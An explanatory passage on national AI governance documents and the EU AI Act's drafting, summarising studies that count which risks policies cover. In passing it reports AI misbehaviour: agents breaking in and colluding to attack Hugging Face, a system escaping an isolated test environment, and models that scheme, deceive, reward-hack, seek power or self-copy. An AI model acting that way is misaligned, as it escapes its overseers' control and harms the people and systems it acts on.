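India's government published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines aim to spread AI quickly and to reach people whom earlier technologies left out, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". Their main failure story is misuse, especially deepfakes that target women and children. They also list discrimination and loss of control as risks, and recommend human oversight. They use "systemic risk" in yet another sense, to mean disruption to the supply of AI when a few companies dominate the market or governments quarrel.

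The guidelines recommend an expert committee, a database of incidents and a larger role for India's AI Safety Institute, but no new AI statute. They argue that existing laws cover most of the harms, since a person who impersonates someone with a deepfake can be charged under information technology and criminal law. The binding rule that followed also deals with deepfakes, and since February 2026 it has required online platforms to label realistic synthetic media and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order.

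Japanese legislators passed an AI promotion law in May 2025. The law mentions that improper use of AI could assist crime, leak personal data or infringe copyright, which is mostly tool misuse. But the main worry behind it is that Japan has been slow to adopt AI and invest in it. That December, the Cabinet adopted a basic plan under the law, which aims for 80 per cent of the public to use AI eventually.

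The operative provisions match that worry. They set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and oblige companies to cooperate with government policy. When improper use of AI harms someone's rights, the government can investigate and advise the companies involved. The law contains no fines, so a company that ignores the advice mainly risks its reputation, unless it has broken another law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, goes much further. It has no recitals, and its first article combines protecting people's rights and dignity with national competitiveness. Its detailed duties follow the systemic-accident story. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, for uses such as medical care, hiring and loans, must manage risks, explain results where technically possible, and arrange for human oversight. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with generative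 AI and label deepfakes.

A separate duty covers systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor safety incidents. Like the EU definition of systemic risk, the duty applies whatever causes the risk, so a developer would have to consider loss of control even though the article does not name it. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

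### Thirteen African strategies and a continental one

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read in full the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the African Union, and coded the tone of each. They coded eight of the fourteen texts as "instrumental" (presenting AI as a development tool that needs management), four as "enthusiastic" (presenting it as an opportunity) and two as "cautious" (presenting it as something that calls for restraint). All fourteen received the highest rating for emphasis on development, but their ratings for safety ranged from low to high.

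Iluobe and Selvan also read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten countries and the African Union, and sorted the speakers' governments into three groups. Development Champions talk about growth and give little attention to risk, Governance Advocates stress ethics and regulation, and Strategic Balancers combine ambitious development plans with serious discussion of governance. Nine countries and the African Union appear in both sets of documents.

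| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group, based on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
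| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |

Four governments rated higher on safety in their strategies than in their speeches, and only South Africa rated lower. Ethiopia had the widest gap. Officials may add a chapter on risk because readers expect one in a strategy, while ministers may use speeches to talk about what they care about most. But the samples are small, and Iluobe and Selvan included only speeches that focused on AI and left out some material because of language barriers.

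The study warns that the strategies have an "abundance bias", because their visionary language may go beyond what a government can soon carry out. This is hard to detect from the text, since a strategy can describe a regulator in detail without giving it staff or money. The study rated thirteen of the fourteen documents "substantive" in institutional detail, which covers monitoring and enforcement, yet it concludes that governments probably cannot deliver the safety measures these documents describe.

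When African governments do discuss harm, they mostly write about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Some of these are tool misuse and others are systemic accidents. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk, and Kenya's lists "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms among the problems to govern. For many of these harms, the binding rules are in data-protection laws that contain little about AI. Kenya's 2019 act and Nigeria's 2023 act, for instance, both limit decisions that a machine makes about a person without human involvement.

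### The failure of being left behind

Iluobe and Selvan open their study with Ethiopian prime minister Abiy Ahmed's remark, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". In this fourth story, the harm comes from having too little AI, or having it only on someone else's terms. The coding rule excludes such passages, but they often take up more of a strategy than the failures it counts, and they have their own culprits and remedies.

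A government that fears being slow blames its own hesitation and responds with spending, training and lighter regulation. Japan's law fits this pattern. Where the fear is dependence, governments blame foreign companies or rival states and want their own chips, data and models. The two aims can conflict. For example, if a health ministry buys a foreign model to read X-rays in every district hospital, patients get better diagnoses and the country catches up with richer ones, but the supplier can then raise the price or withdraw the service.

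China's AI safety framework, drafted by TC260, lists dependence on other countries as a safety risk. In 2024 TC260 warned that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", and the warning is still in version 3.0. In Stone's terms this is an intentional cause, with a foreign government as the culprit. The framework also lists the risk that an AI seizes power, and remedies for a chip shortage make it easier to build advanced AI.

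The fear has a solid basis. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly foreign customers can lose access. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that trade barriers between the AI powers would make low-income countries highly dependent on the states that lead in AI.

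Governments seem to prioritize building AI capacity more than other groups do. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most others put safety first. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies from around the world. Building national capacity was a goal in 61 of them, becoming an AI leader in 59, and human rights in only 23. Ambition to lead and fear of falling behind are different motives, but both direct money and attention towards more AI.

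#### What the story displaces

Iluobe and Selvan argue that once a government treats AI mainly as a development opportunity, safety starts to look secondary or even obstructive. They point out that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses have already reached African countries, so the sympathetic explanation, that a government short of hospitals and electricity is right to leave uncertain risks for later, is incomplete. They also think large technology firms help decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

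Their data support only part of the argument. Every strategy they coded gave development the highest emphasis, including those of Nigeria and Morocco, which also rated high on safety. A strong emphasis on development therefore does not always displace safety, and something else must explain why Senegal's strategy rated low on it. Because the sample includes no strategies that put little emphasis on development, it cannot show whether governments with that approach would write more about harm.

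Iluobe and Selvan have better evidence that certain kinds of harm are left out. They distinguish "proximate" risks, which come from systems already in use, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weakened oversight, or advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. African governments discussed proximate risks unevenly and structural risks hardly at all. Unlike a deepfake of a politician, a gradual loss of bargaining power does not have a victim or fall under familiar laws. Iluobe and Selvan also list dependence on foreign technology as a structural risk. A government preoccupied with catching up may buy whatever is available and notice its dependence only when changing supplier has become too expensive.

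Falling behind can also exclude a country from writing the rules. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African languages and infrastructure. For these governments, building capacity and improving safety partly require the same investment, because a country without skilled testers cannot check an imported model. Iluobe and Selvan similarly call the trade-off between innovation and safety largely artificial. This holds for skills and testing but less for money and time, since a ministry that delays a medical system for six months of tests also delays its benefits.

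### Do countries fall into three blocs?

Commentators often sort AI policy into an American model led by innovation, a European one led by regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. GIGA similarly groups China, Russia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as autocracies with a state-led model. If these blocs were real, a country's strategy should resemble those of its political allies.

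Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, compared the latest strategies of 56 countries. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Because they did not score by keywords, two strategies that use different vocabulary can still be rated similar. They then used a clustering method to group the countries with the most similar profiles.

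The strategies fell into four groups, none of which matched a bloc. One group includes the strategies of China, India, Japan, Singapore and Estonia, which stress the economy and public services without leaning strongly towards ethics and regulation. A second includes those of South Korea, France, Germany and Saudi Arabia, which give more weight to ethics and regulation. A third includes those of the United States, Britain, Sweden, Brazil and Ethiopia. The fourth is a small group, including those of the United Arab Emirates and Finland, that touches only lightly on every theme.

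This is good evidence against using blocs to guess what a strategy emphasises, but it does not fully refute GIGA's claim, which also concerns what states do with AI, including surveillance and military use. None of the eight themes is about how AI causes harm, so India and China can share a group even though Indian drafters worried mainly about deepfakes and Chinese drafters also imagined a self-aware machine taking power.

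Regional groupings also depend on how strategies are compared. Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies closely match the African Union's on goals, approaches and principles. Antoine and Chalmers measured emphasis and grouped Ethiopia with the United States and Malawi with Finland. Both results can be right, because strategies may list the same goals but give them different amounts of space. Faveri and Bhasin also excluded strategies not written in English, so their comparison leaves out some national traditions.

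A country's group can even depend on which document is analysed. Antoine and Chalmers used the US Action Plan of 2025, and they note that the March 2026 legislative framework would put the country elsewhere on their map. They recommend reading the texts themselves rather than relying on the three-bloc story, including when anticipating regulation. That advice works for South Korea, whose strategy leans towards regulation and which has a broad AI statute, but not for China. China's strategy does not lean towards regulation, yet the country has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act.

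## Which risks do the documents leave out?

Comparing whole strategies shows what governments emphasise. To find the dangers they never mention, a researcher has to start with a list of risks and search the texts for each one. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) does this for 684 US federal documents. Nearly half mention security flaws in AI systems, but only 38 mention an AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's. None mentions the welfare of AI systems.

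### How a language model coded the documents

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. Hung and colleagues kept the federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or a signature, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The sample includes statutes, executive orders, agency papers and bills that never passed. It ends before Trump's orders of June 2026 and the break-ins by AI agents that summer.

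The list of 24 risks comes from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Every document received a score for every risk:

- 1 if it does not mention the risk;
- 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures;
- 3 if it sets out detailed measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

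A document covers a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. For example, a bill that creates an oversight board does not cover "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, assigned the scores. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test for a model that then coded about a thousand texts, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping project, says a systematic validation is still under way.

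Hung and colleagues measure breadth, the share of the 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that score a 3 for detailed treatment. Toxic content, AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm have the same breadth, with 38 documents each. But the number of documents that treat the risk in detail is 17 for toxic content, 10 for AI pursuing its own goals and only two for environmental harm.

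| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 (breadth) | Documents that treat it in detail | Share of mentions (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
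| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |

"Security flaws" are weaknesses that let someone break into an AI system or manipulate it, while "cyberattacks and weapons" covers people using AI to attack others. The figure of 112 for cyberattacks and weapons may be wrong, because the study's appendix lists the definitions of cyberattacks and fraud under each other's names. If the counts were also swapped, the correct figure is 160.

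Most mentions are brief. No risk reaches a depth of 50 per cent, and the most widely mentioned risks are often covered in little depth. Hung and colleagues suggest that drafters may want to keep rules flexible, but that some texts may also be symbolic, acknowledging a danger without requiring anyone to deal with it. They found documents that call for agencies to draw up a plan for managing security flaws but give no criteria for judging whether the plan works.

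Multi-agent risks include collusion between AI systems and failures that spread from one system to another. Only nine of the 684 documents mentioned these risks, and one discussed them in detail. Six months after the sample ended, AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

### What counts as an AI's own goals

MIT's category is wider than goal misspecification, or a wrongly written objective, so the count of 38 does not measure how many documents deal with that risk. The category covers any AI that behaves in ways that conflict with ethics or with human wishes, especially those of its designers or users. Its definition lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as possible causes, and deception, power-seeking and self-copying as possible results.

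This category would include the hospital agent that reclassifies waiting patients, a model that learned the wrong lesson from a sound training signal, and a model that schemes against its developer, as in a creature-rebellion story. A bill could therefore count towards the 38 by warning about rogue AI without considering who wrote the AI's instructions.

Probably far fewer than 38 documents are about goal misspecification, although the model may have classified a few under "lack of robustness" instead. The 2016 research plan that named the problem is too old to be in the sample.

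### Do experts worry about the same risks?

A low count matters only if the risk is serious. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

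Experts estimated how likely each risk in their own field was to cause each of five levels of harm by 2030, dividing 100 percentage points among the levels. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective steps.

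| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards | Federal documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 18.0% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% | 16.4% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 3.1% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 5.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 36.7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 13.3% |

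All of these except an AI's own goals were among the five risks with the highest average severity. The largest mismatch is for power centralisation, meaning that AI concentrates wealth and influence among its owners. Experts gave it nearly the same chance of catastrophe as weapons, but fewer than a fifth as many documents mention it. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are also best placed to capture its benefits.

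More than a third of the documents mention competitive dynamics, the category for races that push developers to release unsafe systems, so it seems to be an exception. But only 41 of them treat the risk in detail. Some of the 251 mentions may instead reflect a fear of falling behind, since federal texts often mention a race because their drafters want to win it.

TechTarget, a technology publisher, argues that policymakers respond fastest to dangers that fit existing security frameworks. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the survey and co-founded an AI governance company, told TechTarget that a perfectly secure model may still be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire. The document counts only partly support TechTarget's argument. Security flaws rank first, but governance failure and poor robustness come next, and neither is mainly about attackers.

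The experts' percentages are opinions, and probably somewhat high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and that such experts tend to give higher odds of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The panels for individual risks ranged from 34 people, for environmental harm, to 163. The top risks are also nearly tied, with average severity between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. These problems cast more doubt on small differences in rank than on a gap as wide as the one for power centralisation.

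A severity rating also cannot show how many documents should cover a risk. Biased hiring software may never cause a catastrophe, but it could justify many rules because it affects so many people. And one good law can reduce a severe risk more than 50 bills that mention it.

### A second count, with company policies included

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) took a smaller and more varied sample of 21 instruments, chosen for prominence, geographic spread and relevance to the most advanced AI. They include the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Franklin scored each instrument against 29 risks: 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention without operative provisions, 2 for specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement.

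The average score was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories. When each instrument was paired with each category, 58 per cent of the pairings scored 0 and only 2 per cent scored 3. Nearly all the scores of 3 were in two EU laws.

The average sounds worse than it is, because a law on deepfakes, for example, need not cover job losses as well. A law that regulated one risk perfectly, with penalties, and ignored the other 28 would average only 3 ÷ 29, or about 0.10. Franklin's more worrying finding is that 11 of the 29 risks score close to zero across all 21 instruments, so no specialised law in the sample adequately covers them. One of the 11 is monitoring for deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its makers' aims.

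Franklin and Hung et al. both find that economic and social risks receive little attention. Economic risks had Franklin's lowest average score, 0.30. Their findings on misalignment seem to differ. "Alignment and control" had Franklin's highest average, 1.04, while Hung et al. found that few federal documents mention an AI's own goals. The difference probably comes from the samples, since Franklin's includes documents from outside the US federal government. Two of these, Anthropic's framework and the EU AI Act, scored 2.3 and 1.3 in that category. The companies' frameworks are voluntary, so none of them scored 3 on any risk.

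Franklin argues that company frameworks cover risks that overlap with the companies' commercial interests and neglect risks the companies contribute to, such as market concentration. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit the simpler one that companies write about what their engineers can test. Franklin scored the instruments alone, but published the scores and supporting excerpts so that others can challenge the scoring.

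### How far to trust the low counts

Much of AGORA never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes it as mainly proposed US government documents. A newsletter's summary of the project's April 2026 update, Steven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that of the documents classed as binding law, 44 per cent were in force, 43 per cent were defunct and 12 per cent were still proposals. Hung and colleagues count a failed bill and a major executive order as one document each, so their figures show what federal drafters paid attention to but little about what anyone is required to do.

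The sample also leaves out state and foreign law. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some kinds of deception by their models, and the EU Code of Practice lists misalignment as a source of systemic risk. Someone who read only the federal count might wrongly conclude that no regulator had dealt with the problem.

The language model's errors cast less doubt on the low counts than on the high ones. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the model tends to mark risks as covered when they are not, particularly when a text contains general language about governance. That could inflate the count of 267 documents on governance failure. It would also mean the true figure for power centralisation is, if anything, below 21.

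The bottom of the list is more dependable than the order at the top, as a comparison with the project's pilot also shows. Governance failure was the most covered risk in the pilot, but security flaws overtook it after the researchers revised the scale and the instructions to the model. AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort were the three least covered risks both times.

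### Omission by silence and omission by scope

A document can omit a risk by silence, when it applies to a situation but does not mention one of its dangers, or by scope, when the drafters state that it does not apply at all. A three-point scale cannot distinguish these omissions because both can score 1.

The EU AI Act never mentions goal misspecification, although its duties apply to systems that could have this problem. Article 2 expressly excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and most research, testing and development before a product goes on sale or into use. The Act still covers tests in real-world conditions.

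If a company builds software exclusively for an army to identify people in drone footage, the act places no duties on the company, no matter how often the software mistakes a farmer for a soldier. If the company also sells the same software to the police, the act's high-risk duties will apply once they take effect.

EU legislators gave reasons for these exclusions in the recitals. National security is the responsibility of member states under the EU treaties, and legislators considered international law a more suitable framework for military AI. For research, they wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid slowing innovation. Stating an exclusion openly at least lets readers know that they must look elsewhere for protection, though they may not find any.

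The research exclusion in the EU AI Act looks riskier after the break-ins of summer 2026. Most of the act might not apply to a developer testing an unreleased system in a supposedly isolated environment until the system escaped. The EU Code of Practice partly addresses this for the most capable models, since signatories must assess risks during development, but a model that a company never intends to release may still not be covered.

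Military AI can be outside one government's main AI law and central to another's policy. National security is the sector that US federal documents mention most, in 415 of the 684, and 68 per cent of those describe specific measures for it. The archive would not include any classified rules, so the real figure may be higher.

### When other law already applies

Some omissions are reasonable because an older law covers the harm whether or not AI is involved. Finance is the best example. Experts in the survey gave the sector the highest possible vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but for each group of risks, fewer than 30 per cent of the federal documents on that group mention finance.

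Hung and colleagues express such mismatches as a score. They convert the experts' rating from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale, then subtract the share of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate a sector 5 and a fifth of the documents mention it, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Most scores are above zero, but nobody expects every document to discuss every sector, so the scores are useful mainly for ranking. Finance has the widest gap by this measure. When depth is included, finance and health care have the widest gaps.

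AGORA generally excludes laws not written with AI in mind, and banks are subject to many of them. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex and requires them to give reasons for refusing credit. A bank that uses AI to make the decision has the same duties. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this. They present the gaps they found as places to investigate and don't claim that the sectors lack regulation. They add that general rules may still miss problems particular to AI, such as decisions that nobody at the bank can explain.

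An older law justifies leaving a risk out of a policy document only if it gives a duty to someone who could prevent the harm. Environmental laws mostly meet this condition, since a data centre needs planning permission and its power station must meet emissions limits whatever the computers are doing. Existing laws meet it only partly for power centralisation. Competition authorities can block a merger or punish a dominant company for abusing its position, but they generally cannot act against a company that grows powerful by building better models, or against a government that uses AI to strengthen its hold on power.

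Leaving out multi-agent risks can matter more in some sectors than in others. After US share prices briefly collapsed in May 2010, regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. These pauses limit the damage when trading programs react to one another, whatever technology the programs use. AI agents that exchange messages across the internet have no comparable safeguard, so leaving them out is harder to justify.

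The documents leave out AI welfare, and no older law covers it, because legislators and courts treat AI systems as things. The survey cannot show whether this omission matters, because its scale measured only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment, and the experts disagreed about what the question meant. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the AI welfare ratings out of their main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

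## Does the story a document tells predict the rules that follow?

If failure stories shape law, a reader should be able to predict a country's AI rules from the story its government told earlier. Counting the risks that documents mention cannot show whether those mentions lead to rules.

### A claim that could fail

This section tests the claim that the binding AI rules a jurisdiction adopts after publishing a document will mostly address the kind of harm in that document's main failure story. The test pairs a document with one later rule. The pair is a hit if most of the rule's duties, bans or penalties deal with that kind of harm, and a miss otherwise. A rule counts as binding if it obliges someone to act, even if only government officials. A document with no later binding rule gets no score.

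The test excludes summit declarations and recitals. Summit declarations belong to no single jurisdiction, so there is no one set of laws to test them against. The same negotiators write a law's recitals alongside its articles, so a match between the two would not show that the story predicts the rules.

| Document | Story | Later rule | What the rule mostly addresses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
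| US research plan, 2016 | Accident | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Misuse | Miss |
| European Parliament's robotics resolution, 2017 | Accident | Product Liability Directive, 2024 | Accident | Hit |
| China's AI development plan, 2017 | Accident | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Forbidden content | Miss |
| NSCAI report, 2021 | Misuse | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Misuse | Hit |
| UK National AI Strategy, 2021 | Misuse | Intimate-image offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act, 2025 | Misuse | Hit |
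| China's AI safety framework, 2024 | Creature rebellion | Labelling rules, 2025 | Misuse | Miss |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Misuse | Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Misuse | Hit |
| India's AI guidelines, 2025 | Misuse | Deepfake rules, 2026 | Misuse | Hit |

The American research plan and the Chinese framework each list several risks, so the table scores each document on one passage. The plan's passage is about misspecified goals, and the framework's is about a self-aware machine.

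The result is five hits and three misses. The sample is small and chosen by hand, and anyone who picks such pairs already knows both the story and the rules. Two of the scores are also debatable. The 2017 resolution opens with Frankenstein, and a coder who went by that opening instead of the passages on liability would record a rebellion story and a miss. The Chinese measures of 2023 hold a provider responsible for forbidden output no matter who asked for it, and a coder who treated such output as a product fault would change that miss to a hit. The number of hits could therefore range from four to six.

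### Problems with the score

Rules against misuse appear almost everywhere, so a misuse story is likely to match the rule that follows. All four documents with a misuse story had a match. But the later rule mostly addresses misuse in six of the eight rows, including two where the document told a different story. Guessing "misuse" every time, without reading the documents, would therefore be right six times, compared with five for the stories.

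Chance could also produce the result. Of the 56 ways to distribute the two rules that don't target misuse among the eight documents, nine give five hits, so a random shuffle would do as well as the real pairing about one time in six.

The categories are also broad. The NSCAI feared cyberattacks by hostile states, but pairing its report with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law about intimate images, would also count as a match. A stricter test would require the rule to address the same kind of culprit and harm as the story.

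Another problem is that the test excludes the many strategies that never lead to a law, which makes stories look more powerful than they are. But counting those strategies as misses would blame the story for a government's inaction. Drafters may not intend a strategy to produce rules. One policy adviser told Bucher and colleagues that the team had only "very generic goals" in mind, and the researchers concluded that strategies do more to prepare for later governance than to govern.

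European strategies are also hard to use as evidence, because countries whose strategies told different stories are now subject to the same AI Act. Finland's government warned of mass unemployment and the Dutch government warned of privacy breaches, but the act applies in both countries. Scoring each strategy against it separately would count one law about twenty times.

The claim may also have the order backwards, because drafters often write a recital to justify articles they already have. *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) is a note from the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. It introduces a new set of articles for the AI Act and explains that the drafters moved the accompanying recital from elsewhere in the text and updated it to match the new articles.

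A recital and an article can also come from the same outside source. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares an EU act on data centres with proposals that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope had sent to the Commission. AlgorithmWatch found that the Commission had copied both a recital and an article on confidentiality from those proposals. In that case the official reason for the rule did not lead to the rule, because the lobbyists had proposed both.

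The table uses only earlier documents, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. A government that has already decided what to regulate can publish a strategy first to prepare the public.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Council's note comes from a negotiation with an unusually full record of drafts. The Commission had based its 2021 proposal on how people use AI. This approach did not suit general-purpose models, which have thousands of possible uses. Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk works at the institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and helped shape the provisions that followed.

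Slovenia held the Council's rotating six-month chair in November 2021 and was the first to put general-purpose AI into the text of the act, but mainly to exclude it. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the draft recital, under which such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". The act would have applied only when someone combined such a system with a high-risk application.

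France, which chaired the Council next, proposed the opposite in May 2022. If a general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet most of the existing high-risk requirements. A provider could avoid this by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. If it found a statistically significant trend of misuse, it would have to act. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt.

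The recital accompanying these articles describes no failure. It justifies the duties by the need for "fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", meaning between the company that builds a model and the companies that build products on it. The coding rule would leave this recital uncoded, so at this stage the Council had detailed duties but no failure story to explain them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the EU member states adopted their joint position, described in the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). They kept the idea of applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to an implementing act that would follow a consultation and an impact assessment. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have prompted these provisions, because they had been in preparation for months.

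The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call Parliament's text the first draft to take full account of the new systems. The text created separate duties for providers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large quantities of data. Providers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training material.

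That November, France and Germany asked for these rules to be withdrawn. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting early over the request. An adviser to the German member Axel Voss said at that point he would have put the chance of a deal at 10 per cent at most.

The two sides reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour negotiating session. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have only the last two duties. Providers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must also evaluate and adversarially test their models, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. *Taxonomy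 to Regulation* (2024) records that the member states unanimously approved the compromise in February 2024.

### Legal powers, templates, shocks and lobbying

The EU's legal powers explain the form of these rules. Gstrein and colleagues point out that the act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the Union harmonise national rules for its internal market. The duties therefore begin when a company puts a model on that market. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical commentary, adds a budgetary motive, arguing that "When you cannot spend at scale, you legislate." The EU's budget is about 1 per cent of its members' income.

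The point about money is somewhat overstated. Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti (2026), in *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance*, agree that the EU has far-reaching powers over its market, but also describe a €750 billion recovery fund with digital technology among its priorities. More importantly, the EU had the same powers in 2021 as in 2023. Those powers can explain why it passed a product law while a US president issued orders, but not why general-purpose models were added between the first draft and the last.

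Ready-made templates explain the French draft of 2022 well. Its central article mostly cites, by number, existing articles on risk management, data, documentation, instructions and accuracy. To make them fit, the drafters added that "intended purpose" should mean any possible high-risk use. Templates can also spread without their original stories, as happened when New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk.

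The final act, however, departs from the template. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes a governance track for general-purpose AI that runs parallel to the risk categories. A note that the Council of the EU circulated during the last talks explains that national market authorities would supervise AI systems, but the new rules for models would need more central oversight by an AI Office, which has no equivalent in ordinary product-safety law.

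The release of ChatGPT explains the urgency. Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission official and the main author of the original draft, said in an interview quoted by Silicon Continent that the release created "enormous time pressure". The terms of both the Commission and Parliament were due to end in 2024, and politicians wanted a law before then. Uuk dates the problem earlier but writes that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore".

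Mazzini and Uuk each have a stake in their own account. Mazzini now doubts that AI technology should be regulated at all, and Uuk is defending provisions his employer wanted. The sequence of drafts supports Uuk's account of when the work began and Mazzini's account of what sped it up.

The same shock can lead to different rules. Legislators could have treated ChatGPT as a problem of cheating in schools, copyright or lost jobs. Mazzini recalled the "apocalyptic scenarios" of 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned of human extinction. If that account is right, a story influenced how legislators interpreted ChatGPT. Shocks also change stories. Two months after the break-ins of July 2026, Chinese officials rewrote their account of losing control. A story and a rule can therefore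 match because both followed the same shock, even if neither influenced the other.

Lobbying mostly explains what the drafters took out. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports, from documents released under freedom of information rules, that OpenAI met Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a paper that September. The company argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, "is not a high-risk system" by itself. It also objected to an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. Parliament's text of June 2023 did not include that amendment.

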